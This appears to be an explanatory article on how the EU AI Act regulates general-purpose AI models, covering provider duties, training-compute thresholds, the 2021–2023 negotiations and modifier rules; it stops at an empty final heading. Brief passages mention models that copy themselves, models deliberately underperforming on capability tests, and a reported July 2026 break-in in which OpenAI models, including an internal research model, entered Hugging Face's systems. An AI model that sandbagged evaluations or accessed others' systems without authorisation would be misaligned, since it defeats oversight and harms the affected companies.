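# Regulating foundation models: what their makers must tell the companies that build on them, and training compute as the trigger for stricter rules

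## What is a foundation model, and who are the parties that the rules bind?

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once, on very broad data, and that many companies then build into their own products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Two companies that had no part in training a model may both build products on it, one to answer a bank's customers and the other to check a hospital's bills for errors.

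The European Union regulates these models through the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act covers finished products and how people use them, but one chapter covers the models beneath those products. It requires the companies that make the models to document each one and to tell the businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious dangers and reduce those they find.

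*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The report rejected "general-purpose model" because it fails to convey that the model is unfinished and that someone has to adapt it before it does a particular job. European legislators chose a nearly identical term, "general-purpose AI model", and defined it mainly by the model's ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to fit into a variety of other products. The two terms cover nearly the same models, though borderline cases need a separate legal test.

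### How one model reaches many people

Training starts from a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, often many billions of them. For a language model, the developer's software gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it by hand, so developers can use enormous amounts of it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

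The resulting network has no single purpose. A company can adapt it to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is known as fine-tuning, or by writing instructions in ordinary language. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks fairly well from a description alone, even though OpenAI had never explicitly trained it for them.

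In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a large AI company trains a language model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send text to the model and receive answers. A software firm in Munich pays for access, writes instructions for comparing a CV with a job description, adds a screen for recruiters and a database of applications, and sells the result as a hiring tool. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to rank applicants for jobs in its shops.

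An applicant whom the tool ranks near the bottom has dealt only with the supermarket and has probably never heard of the firm in Munich. That firm never saw the data on which the AI company trained the model, and it may not know how well the model reads a CV in Polish unless the AI company tells it or it runs its own tests. The AI company may not know that its model is ranking applicants.

Products built on a foundation model can inherit its faults as well as its abilities. If the model behind the Munich tool tends to mark down CVs with gaps for childcare, the tool may do the same, and so may a competitor's tool that relies on the same model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted version inherits the defects of the original. That is a little too strong for finished products, since a careful firm can find a fault and partly correct it if it knows what to test for.

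### The model, the system and the companies around them

Under the AI Act, the hiring tool is an AI system, and the language model inside it is only a component. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts to it, such as a user interface (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The boundary between model and system is easy to see in the hiring tool, because one company provides the model and another provides the system, but it is less clear in other products. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how terms from earlier kinds of machine learning fit today's language models poorly, even though laws such as the AI Act assign separate duties to the providers of models and of systems. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending an email or running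 code, are one example. The Act has no separate category for them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, considers that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will itself be an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply.

The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page says that a model provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A contractor that trains a model for a client is not the provider if the client puts its own name on the result. An American or Chinese developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and must also generally appoint a representative in the EU.

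The Munich firm is a downstream provider because it builds a model into its own AI system. A company can be both a model provider and a downstream provider, as OpenAI is when it makes models and runs ChatGPT. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company owes the duties for the model as well as those for the system. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law and form the basis for its enforcement, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

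The supermarket chain is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. Purely private use does not count. The applicant has no role in this scheme, although she has the most to lose from a bad ranking.

If the Munich firm is unhappy with the model's results and trains it further on several years of past hiring decisions, it also becomes a downstream modifier. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model, with the paperwork that entails, only when the change is significant, though a literal reading of the rules might cover any further training. Its rough threshold is further training that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present, and a small firm that fine-tunes a large model will normally stay far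 below it.

The chapter on general-purpose AI models binds only one of these parties, the model provider. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. The employer is not the model's provider and does not have to check that the model complies with the Act. The same is true of the supermarket. The supermarket and the Munich firm may have duties of their own under the rules on AI systems. The chapter on models entitles the Munich firm to information from the model provider, which must explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that intend to build on it.

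### Training compute, and how large the numbers are

The AI Act does not treat all model providers alike, and it sorts them largely by the amount of computation that went into the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one elementary calculation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is a quantity and not a speed, like the kilometres on a car's odometer. (Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure for operations per second, which is a speed.)

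The European Commission notes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights in the model multiplied by the number of training examples. This is because each piece of training text sets off calculations that involve the weights. Training compute is therefore a convenient single measure of the size of a training effort, but whether it also measures how capable or dangerous the finished model is is disputed.

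The figures 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 recur in the rules. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a small language model with one billion weights took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, processors that Nvidia designed for AI. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips averaged half that speed, the Commission calculated a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same arithmetic gives the following for the three figures in the rules.

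| Training compute | Chip-hours on H100s | Time on one chip | Time on 10,000 chips | Where the figure matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | about 56,000 | 6.4 years | under 6 hours | The Commission's rough marker for a general-purpose AI model |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 5.6 million | 640 years | 23 days | The AI Act's line for the stricter duties |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 56 million | 6,400 years | nearly 8 months | The line in several American rules |

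A small company could rent enough chips for the first of these runs. The last requires a very large data centre or a very long time. Newer chips shorten the times but don't affect the thresholds, which are based on the number of operations, not their speed.

### Two tiers of duties for models, and a separate category for uses

The lower tier applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Each provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, and give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties under certain conditions. The upper tier covers "general-purpose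 AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could therefore do harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Providers in this tier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission, open-source providers in this tier get no exemption.

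The Act's term "high-risk AI system" is easy to confuse with "systemic risk". A system is high-risk if its intended use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's examples include deciding who gets a certain job, loan or medical treatment. The category depends on the system's use, regardless of training compute. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as a high-risk use, so the Munich firm's tool would ordinarily be a high-risk system even if the model inside it were small and cheap. An app that writes birthday poems is not high-risk, even if its model was trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, but the model's provider must still meet every duty of the upper tier.

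### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. Its duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including by demanding information and imposing fines, only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission treats all later versions that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever names the provider sells them under. The Commission acknowledges that a release that looks new may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders cannot always tell whether it does, because the answer may depend on unpublished details of the training.

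The rules for high-risk systems come later still. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay.

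The postponement did not change the duties of model providers. In December 2026 the AI company in the example, if its model is recent enough, must already tell the Munich firm what the model can and cannot do, and risks a fine if it doesn't. But the high-risk duties that this information should help the Munich firm meet will not apply for another year.

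## Why does the law regulate the model itself, and not only its uses?

The AI company in the hiring example owes the Munich firm an explanation of its model only because legislators changed the AI Act after it was proposed. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and required some transparency about certain others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected at most 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

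Under that plan, nearly all the duties fell on whoever turned a model into a product. Suppliers of ready-trained models only had to cooperate "as appropriate". Kutterer explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that product makers would get the information they needed from their suppliers. That is reasonable for a narrow model, since buyer and seller both know what it is for. But a model that can rank CVs, write poems and find bugs in software has no single purpose for the law to classify. The law would have applied only once somebody built the model into a high-risk product, and would then have held a firm responsible that had never seen the training data.

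### From uses to models, 2021 to 2023

The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments sit, must both agree to an EU law of this kind. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months, and successive chairs treated general-purpose AI differently. Slovenia explicitly excluded it in November 2021. In the first half of 2022, France added a title that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Council, by then chaired by the Czech government, kept this extension in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022 but left the Commission to settle the details later. Kutterer notes that postponing the details avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging.

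The Council's provisions, in a new Article 4b, still depended on use. A provider could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The Munich firm might then have received a clause forbidding it to build a hiring tool but no information about how well the model reads CVs.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the Council settled its position, but the Parliament had time to react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted Article 28b. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* notes that this brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time. The article covered every such model, including open-source ones, whatever people used it for. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, check their training data for bias, and involve independent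 experts in testing. They would also have had to write instructions clear enough for downstream providers to meet their own duties, and register the model in an EU database. The article had no size threshold, so a small laboratory would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to merge the texts in closed negotiations known as trilogues. After the session of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to agreeing on tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. People familiar with the talks told Gulf News that the plan was meant to restrain models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed a plan for supervision on 7 November. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the plan gave the Commission exclusive powers to investigate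 and enforce some of the duties, and included adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for "high-impact" models.

The agreement broke down within days. France and Germany wanted the approach withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said in an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as they left the room, he would have put the law's chance of passing at 10% at most.

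The two governments, joined by Italy, set out their alternative in an informal position statement, or "non-paper", titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed comprehensive regulation of AI systems, but for foundation models they preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". TechInformed quotes them as saying that the inherent risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology. Developers would write model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limitations. A governance body would draw up guidelines and check how developers used the cards. According to The Decoder, a European authority might be set up if breaches of the code came to light after some time.

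That much is documented, but the accounts of the governments' motives come from others. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany feared for domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. *AI Act at risk* (2023), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, went further and said that the three governments had acted under pressure from their own AI companies.

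On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers, weakened the duties and used the term "general-purpose AI models". Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators still made no progress on foundation models when they met on 27 November. The next day the Spanish presidency sent governments a merged text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). This text placed duties directly on the makers of models, as the Parliament wanted, but let them show compliance through codes of practice.

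That text still required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. By 6 December, a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), applied the explicit duty to evaluate only to models with systemic risk. Providers in the lower tier mainly had to document their models, including the results of any evaluation, and inform the companies that build on them. A footnote in both drafts suggested using model cards for this. The draft therefore kept the non-paper's main instruments but backed them with binding duties. Negotiators reached the deal on 8 December, after a final session that lasted 37 hours, according to the commissioner in charge (Breton, 2023, *The European AI Act is here!*).

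### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

Supporters of duties on models pointed out that products can inherit a model's faults. A hundred firms building on the same model could each pay to look for the same fault, but none could inspect the training data or retrain the original model. The maker can do both, and needs to do so only once. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares the model to a wholesale component in telecommunications. Those who wanted to regulate the whole production chain saw little sense in rules that applied only from the finished product onward.

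Opponents replied that the maker cannot know what matters in each product. A hiring tool's fairness also depends on the instructions the Munich firm writes, the job applications it feeds in and how the recruiter uses the ranking. Fifteen industry associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk uses of these models, not the underlying technology.

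Both sides are partly right, because the maker is best placed to find weaknesses in the model and the downstream provider is best placed to find those that appear only in its product. This is a good reason to make the maker share what it knows, but not to make it guarantee that every product will be safe. The lower tier of the final deal is close to that position. Kutterer points out that the deal is inconsistent, however, because a firm that buys a narrow model may inherit biased data just as easily as one that builds on a foundation model, yet the deal left it to negotiate for information by contract.

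Relying on a code of conduct was a weakness of the non-paper's plan, because developers have the least reason to publish limitations that would put customers off. A customer who received a model card that made the model look better than it was would have had little recourse. A code could still have covered the same information as a law, and the three governments had a fair point about "un-tested norms", since few agreed methods for testing these models existed in 2023. Developers can also revise a code faster than legislators can amend a law.

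The upper tier needs a different justification, because its duties go well beyond providing information. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023), a lobbying paper, makes the fullest case against this tier. Google compared two models trained with the same amount of computation, one by a developer that checks its data and tests for safety throughout, and the other by a developer that does neither. It argued that the amount of computation doesn't reveal the difference in risk between them. The number of users is no better a guide, in Google's view, since millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks while a few officials rely on another for decisions in a critical sector. If so, a law that sorts models by size would burden safe models while missing dangerous ones.

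But some harms involve no regulated use that the law could attach a duty to. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is unlikely to follow the rules for deployers of high-risk systems. The explanatory text in the December draft listed such dangers: models that make weapons easier to develop, that find and exploit flaws in software, or that copy themselves. The practical places to intervene against these dangers are the model and access to it. Google's paper came close to conceding this. While arguing against counting users, it stated that the harmful capabilities already present in a model drive the risk, and it accepted a code of practice for the most advanced models.

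There was still disagreement about how to identify models with such capabilities. Google wanted to test what models can do, as crash tests do for cars, regardless of how they were built. That is the better method in principle, but Google acknowledged that such tests were "not commonly established or defined", and legislators needed a rule that worked immediately. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) later defended the use of training compute on this basis, as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not which safeguards they need.

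Kutterer raises an objection that is harder to answer. The deal defined systemic risk as risk specific to the most capable models. Yet most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, from false statements to bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a risk already seen in smaller models, even if it grew to affect all of society. The definitions of the central terms are also circular, since each refers to the others.

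### Would duties on models hurt European start-ups?

The economic objection to regulating the model itself is mainly about fixed costs. A large American company already employs lawyers and safety testers, while a young European competitor would have to hire them before it earned much. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology if it wanted to compete with the best.

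Shortly before the final trilogue, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated how much evaluations, documentation and a quality management system would add to the cost of a model. It based the estimate on the Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest text under negotiation, and assumed five extra staff at San Francisco salaries for at least three months.

| Training compute | Known company models above this line, late 2023 | Estimated investment in a model of this size | Cost of compliance, as a share of the investment |
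|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2, one of them unconfirmed | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | none | €2.0 billion | 0.07% |

These are rough calculations by an organisation that was arguing for stricter rules, but even if the true costs were several times higher, they would not determine whether a company could afford to train a model of this size. The six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP were Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was European, so in late 2023 an upper tier starting at either of the first two lines would have cost European start-ups nothing unless they began training models that large.

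The estimates are much less reassuring for small models, which Article 28b would also have covered. The Future Society put the cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000 whatever the size of the model. For a start-up that had spent €2 million on its model, that would add 18% to the cost. The objection was therefore a good one against the Parliament's text but much weaker against a tiered law. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* had proposed a similar solution, with tiers, proportionate duties and waivers for, say, a small company or non-profit that releases an open-source model.

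Exempting the makers of models also shifts work to the companies that build on them. The Munich firm is a European company too, and if its supplier owes it nothing, it has to test the model itself or take the risk. Many more European companies build on large models than train them.

### How the line came to be 10^25

Once negotiators had settled on tiers, they needed a threshold to separate them. The Future Society reports that they discussed figures between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP. The Spanish presidency's text of 28 November presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26, and the draft of 6 December lowered the threshold to 10^25, where it stayed. The articles on classification in these drafts give no reason for either number.

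The higher figure, 10^26, had appeared in a July 2023 paper, quoted by Kutterer, on managing the risks of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The paper suggested that regulators could simply treat any model above a certain amount of computation as potentially dangerous, and gave 10^26 as an example, not as the result of a calculation. The US executive order of October 2023 then used the same figure. The case for 10^26 was that it would leave existing models alone and apply to a next generation with abilities that nobody had yet seen.

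The 10^26 threshold fitted badly with the rest of the Spanish text, which already defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The most advanced models of the day would have fallen below the threshold. The text would also have automatically placed any model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU in the upper tier. In December negotiators dropped that rule and made the number of business users one of the factors the Commission may weigh when it designates a model individually. They also lowered the compute threshold tenfold, so the final version was stricter than the Spanish text on compute but less strict on business users.

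The nearest thing to an official explanation of the threshold came after the deal, at a Commission briefing for journalists. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, an unnamed official said the Commission had chosen a number that would roughly capture the frontier models of the time. The Commission also maintained that negotiators had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, and left companies to calculate their own training compute. So few models were at the frontier that it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen a number to capture them without some idea of which models they were.

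Outsiders could only estimate which models those were, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. The Future Society put it at about 2.1 × 10^25, roughly twice the eventual threshold, and listed a model from Inflection as a possible second. Experts told Fortune (2023) that only GPT-4 would qualify automatically. In a statement the day after the deal, Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because it would cover only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others. The Future Society had recommended binding requirements from 10^24, which would have covered about ten models.

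The number thus reflects where the frontier stood in late 2023, and nobody seems to have derived it from a level of danger. The Commission's research service had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began an internal study of the technical questions in this chapter, including computation, only after the deal, according to the editors' note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

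Negotiators expected the compute threshold to become outdated, so they gave the Commission the power to change it. The November draft had the Commission do this through implementing acts, which give member states more influence. The December draft switched to delegated acts, which the Parliament preferred. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

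## Which models count as general-purpose, and who is their provider?

The AI Act's duties for models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Article 3(63) defines such a model, but the European Commission acknowledged in its July 2025 guidelines that the definition contains no specific criteria a company could use to check its own model.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

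The sentence begins with "an AI model", a term the Act never defines, as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned from outside experts.

The next phrase covers models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". This is an example rather than a condition, because the word "including" comes before it. Recital 97 mentions other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer therefore can't avoid the rules by choosing a different training method.

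The definition mainly requires that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well the model must do them. Recital 98 treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. But it doesn't specify how much data is "large", as the AI Office noted in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025).

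The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it applies equally to downloadable models and those that customers reach through an API. The model must also be one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", but no other product needs to contain it yet.

Finally, the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The July 2026 amendments to the Act focused on other matters. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

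### The Commission's working test

Because the definition is so open, the European Commission uses a simpler test. It considers a model general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language here means speech or text, including computer code. The Commission singles out language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other kind of output does.

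The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson said companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the test covers their models. It is harder for outsiders, because public information is not always enough. According to the same article, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the line and another 126 that might be, so the status of more than a third of the candidates was unclear.

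The test is only an indication, and the European Commission gives several examples of models that meet it but are not general-purpose. One is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech. It produces text and was trained with ten times the compute the test requires, but if transcription is all it does well, it doesn't perform a wide range of tasks. The same reasoning excludes a model that only reads text aloud and one that only writes songs. Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather don't meet the test at all, however much compute went into them, because they don't generate language, or images or video from text.

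A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it "exceptionally" has the necessary range and competence. The Commission gives no worked example, but the annex to its guidelines includes a plausible candidate, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a quarter below the threshold, although the model has nearly four times the number of parameters in Recital 98. Training it on a third more text would have taken it over the threshold, but that extra training is unlikely to have been what made it general-purpose. If it can already translate, summarise and answer questions competently, the legal definition covers it.

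The annex also lists a model with only 600 million parameters that exceeds the compute threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Compute and parameter count can therefore give conflicting indications, and neither settles whether a model meets the definition.

### Why the line moved from 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office had first proposed a threshold ten times lower. In its consultation paper of April 2025, the European Commission presumed that any model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. It based this figure on four models with roughly one to a few billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

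The European Commission explained the change in a footnote to the final guidelines. Academic groups or non-profits had trained several of the original examples purely for research, and the Commission considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models on the new list were trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. The Commission's explanation is a sensible reason for sparing small research groups, but it doesn't quite fit the definition, which depends on what a model can do, not who trained it. A company could sell a model with the same abilities as one of the research models the Commission removed.

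The final test also includes models that produce only speech, which the draft's presumption left out. The draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose, since coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example, so the maker of a specialised coding model has less guidance.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) criticises the guidelines for leaving "significant generality" undefined, so companies still have to assess their models' capabilities closely. This matters most for specialised and borderline models, while the maker of a large chatbot has little to assess.

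### An alternative that tests what the model can do

Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality directly. Their test covers four broad abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and forming abstractions, and reasoning with logic and numbers. It uses more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability every question requires.

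Evaluators then give the model the questions and, for each ability, find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. When they measure one ability, they leave out questions that demand more of another, so that weak arithmetic, for example, doesn't lower the reading score. Regulators can average the four scores or require a pass in, say, three of them.

The researchers applied this to 15 language models. They tried several pass marks but left the choice of an official one to policymakers. The table shows the average scores of five of the models.

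| Model | Average score | Pass at 3.5? | Pass at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The DeepSeek model has 14 billion parameters and learned partly by imitating a much stronger model. It scored higher than Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The test can therefore detect ability that a model's size would not reveal. But a pass mark of 4.0 would exclude Llama 3.1, which can write, translate, program and answer questions on most subjects. Burden and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-4o begin to qualify at about 4.0, yet GPT-4o's own average falls just short. That mark is too strict for the lower tier, which legislators intended to cover many more than just the most capable models.

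A test of ability also has practical drawbacks. Before training starts, a developer can estimate the compute it will use but can only predict how the model will score on such a test. Scores depend on the tools that evaluators let the model use, and they can be misleading if the model has seen the questions in training or deliberately underperforms. In April 2025 the European Commission considered such tests too immature for classifying models, though it has since left open using them later. For now they would be most useful in borderline cases, where a developer argues that a model above the compute threshold is too narrow to count as general-purpose, or the AI Office suspects that a model below it is general enough to count.

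### Who the provider is when several companies are involved

If a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository, the developer remains the provider, not the company that runs the repository. If several organisations develop a model together, the European Commission usually regards the group's coordinator as the provider, but decides case by case.

A model can also reach the EU inside someone else's product. If a software firm in Boston builds an American developer's model into a hiring tool and sells the tool in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too. The American developer is normally the model's provider, even if it never dealt with a European customer.

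The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the model's use in products intended for the EU. If the Boston firm sells its tool there anyway, the firm becomes the provider of the model. It would then have to document a model it did not train, probably without the necessary information. The rule prevents a model from reaching European users with nobody responsible for it, but it also makes the developer's licence terms very important to its customers.

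### Placing on the market, and models that never leave the company

Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through an API or a cloud service, publishing it for download, copying it onto a customer's computers, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app.

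Under the last item on the list, a company can place a model on the market by using it internally, if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The list in the April 2025 draft did not include this. The Commission's reading builds on Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model only if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. An insurer that trained its own language model and used it to decide customers' claims would therefore be a provider, even if no customer used the model directly. The insurer would not be a provider if it used the model only to tidy up meeting minutes.

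The question became more urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's own finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to such models. AI developers increasingly use AI to develop further AI, and much of that work happens internally.

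There are good arguments for covering such a model. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. A company's use of an internal model might also count as "essential" if the company needs the model to develop or run the products it sells. And since the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, an unreleased version of a model already on sale would be covered anyway.

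The main argument against the Commission's position is the exclusion for research in Article 3(63). If a model used only for research is outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, it can't be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk either. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't override its articles. The word "supply" also doesn't easily describe a company using its own model. The Commission's position is strongest for a model that a company uses in its daily business, and weakest for an experimental one that it keeps in the laboratory and never intends to release. But an experimental model can be just as dangerous if it gains access to other companies' computers.

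### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough threshold is an adaptation that uses a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

For an original model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold: a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The following table converts these thresholds into hours on an H100 chip running at half its maximum speed.

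| Original model | Line for the modifier | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.1 million |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 million |
| No systemic risk, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 940,000 |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 19,000 |

A modifier that doesn't know the original figure therefore faces a much lower threshold. For the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold drops to a fiftieth of what it would otherwise be, and a thousand rented chips would reach it in less than a day. Modifiers so have a strong reason to ask the original provider for the number.

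In its April 2025 draft, the European Commission proposed fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the lower tier and 3 × 10^24 for the upper. It later replaced these with a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. Under the draft, a company could have become a provider simply because it chose a large model to adapt.

But the final guidelines seem to have opened a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for the upper tier, and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold. The draft would have made the second company the provider of a model with systemic risk, because nobody had yet assessed the model for such risks. Under the final guidelines, the company would normally not become a provider at all, because its modification used less than a third of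 the original model's compute. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since the one-third threshold is only an indication.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a lower-tier model must document only its own changes and the new data. Its copyright policy and training summary must cover only that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the upper tier's duties for the modified model.

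If the Munich firm from the hiring example trains the model further through the AI company's API, the firm may not count as the modifier. The European Commission suggests that this may depend on who controls the model's weights, which here is the AI company.

### Small modifications with large effects

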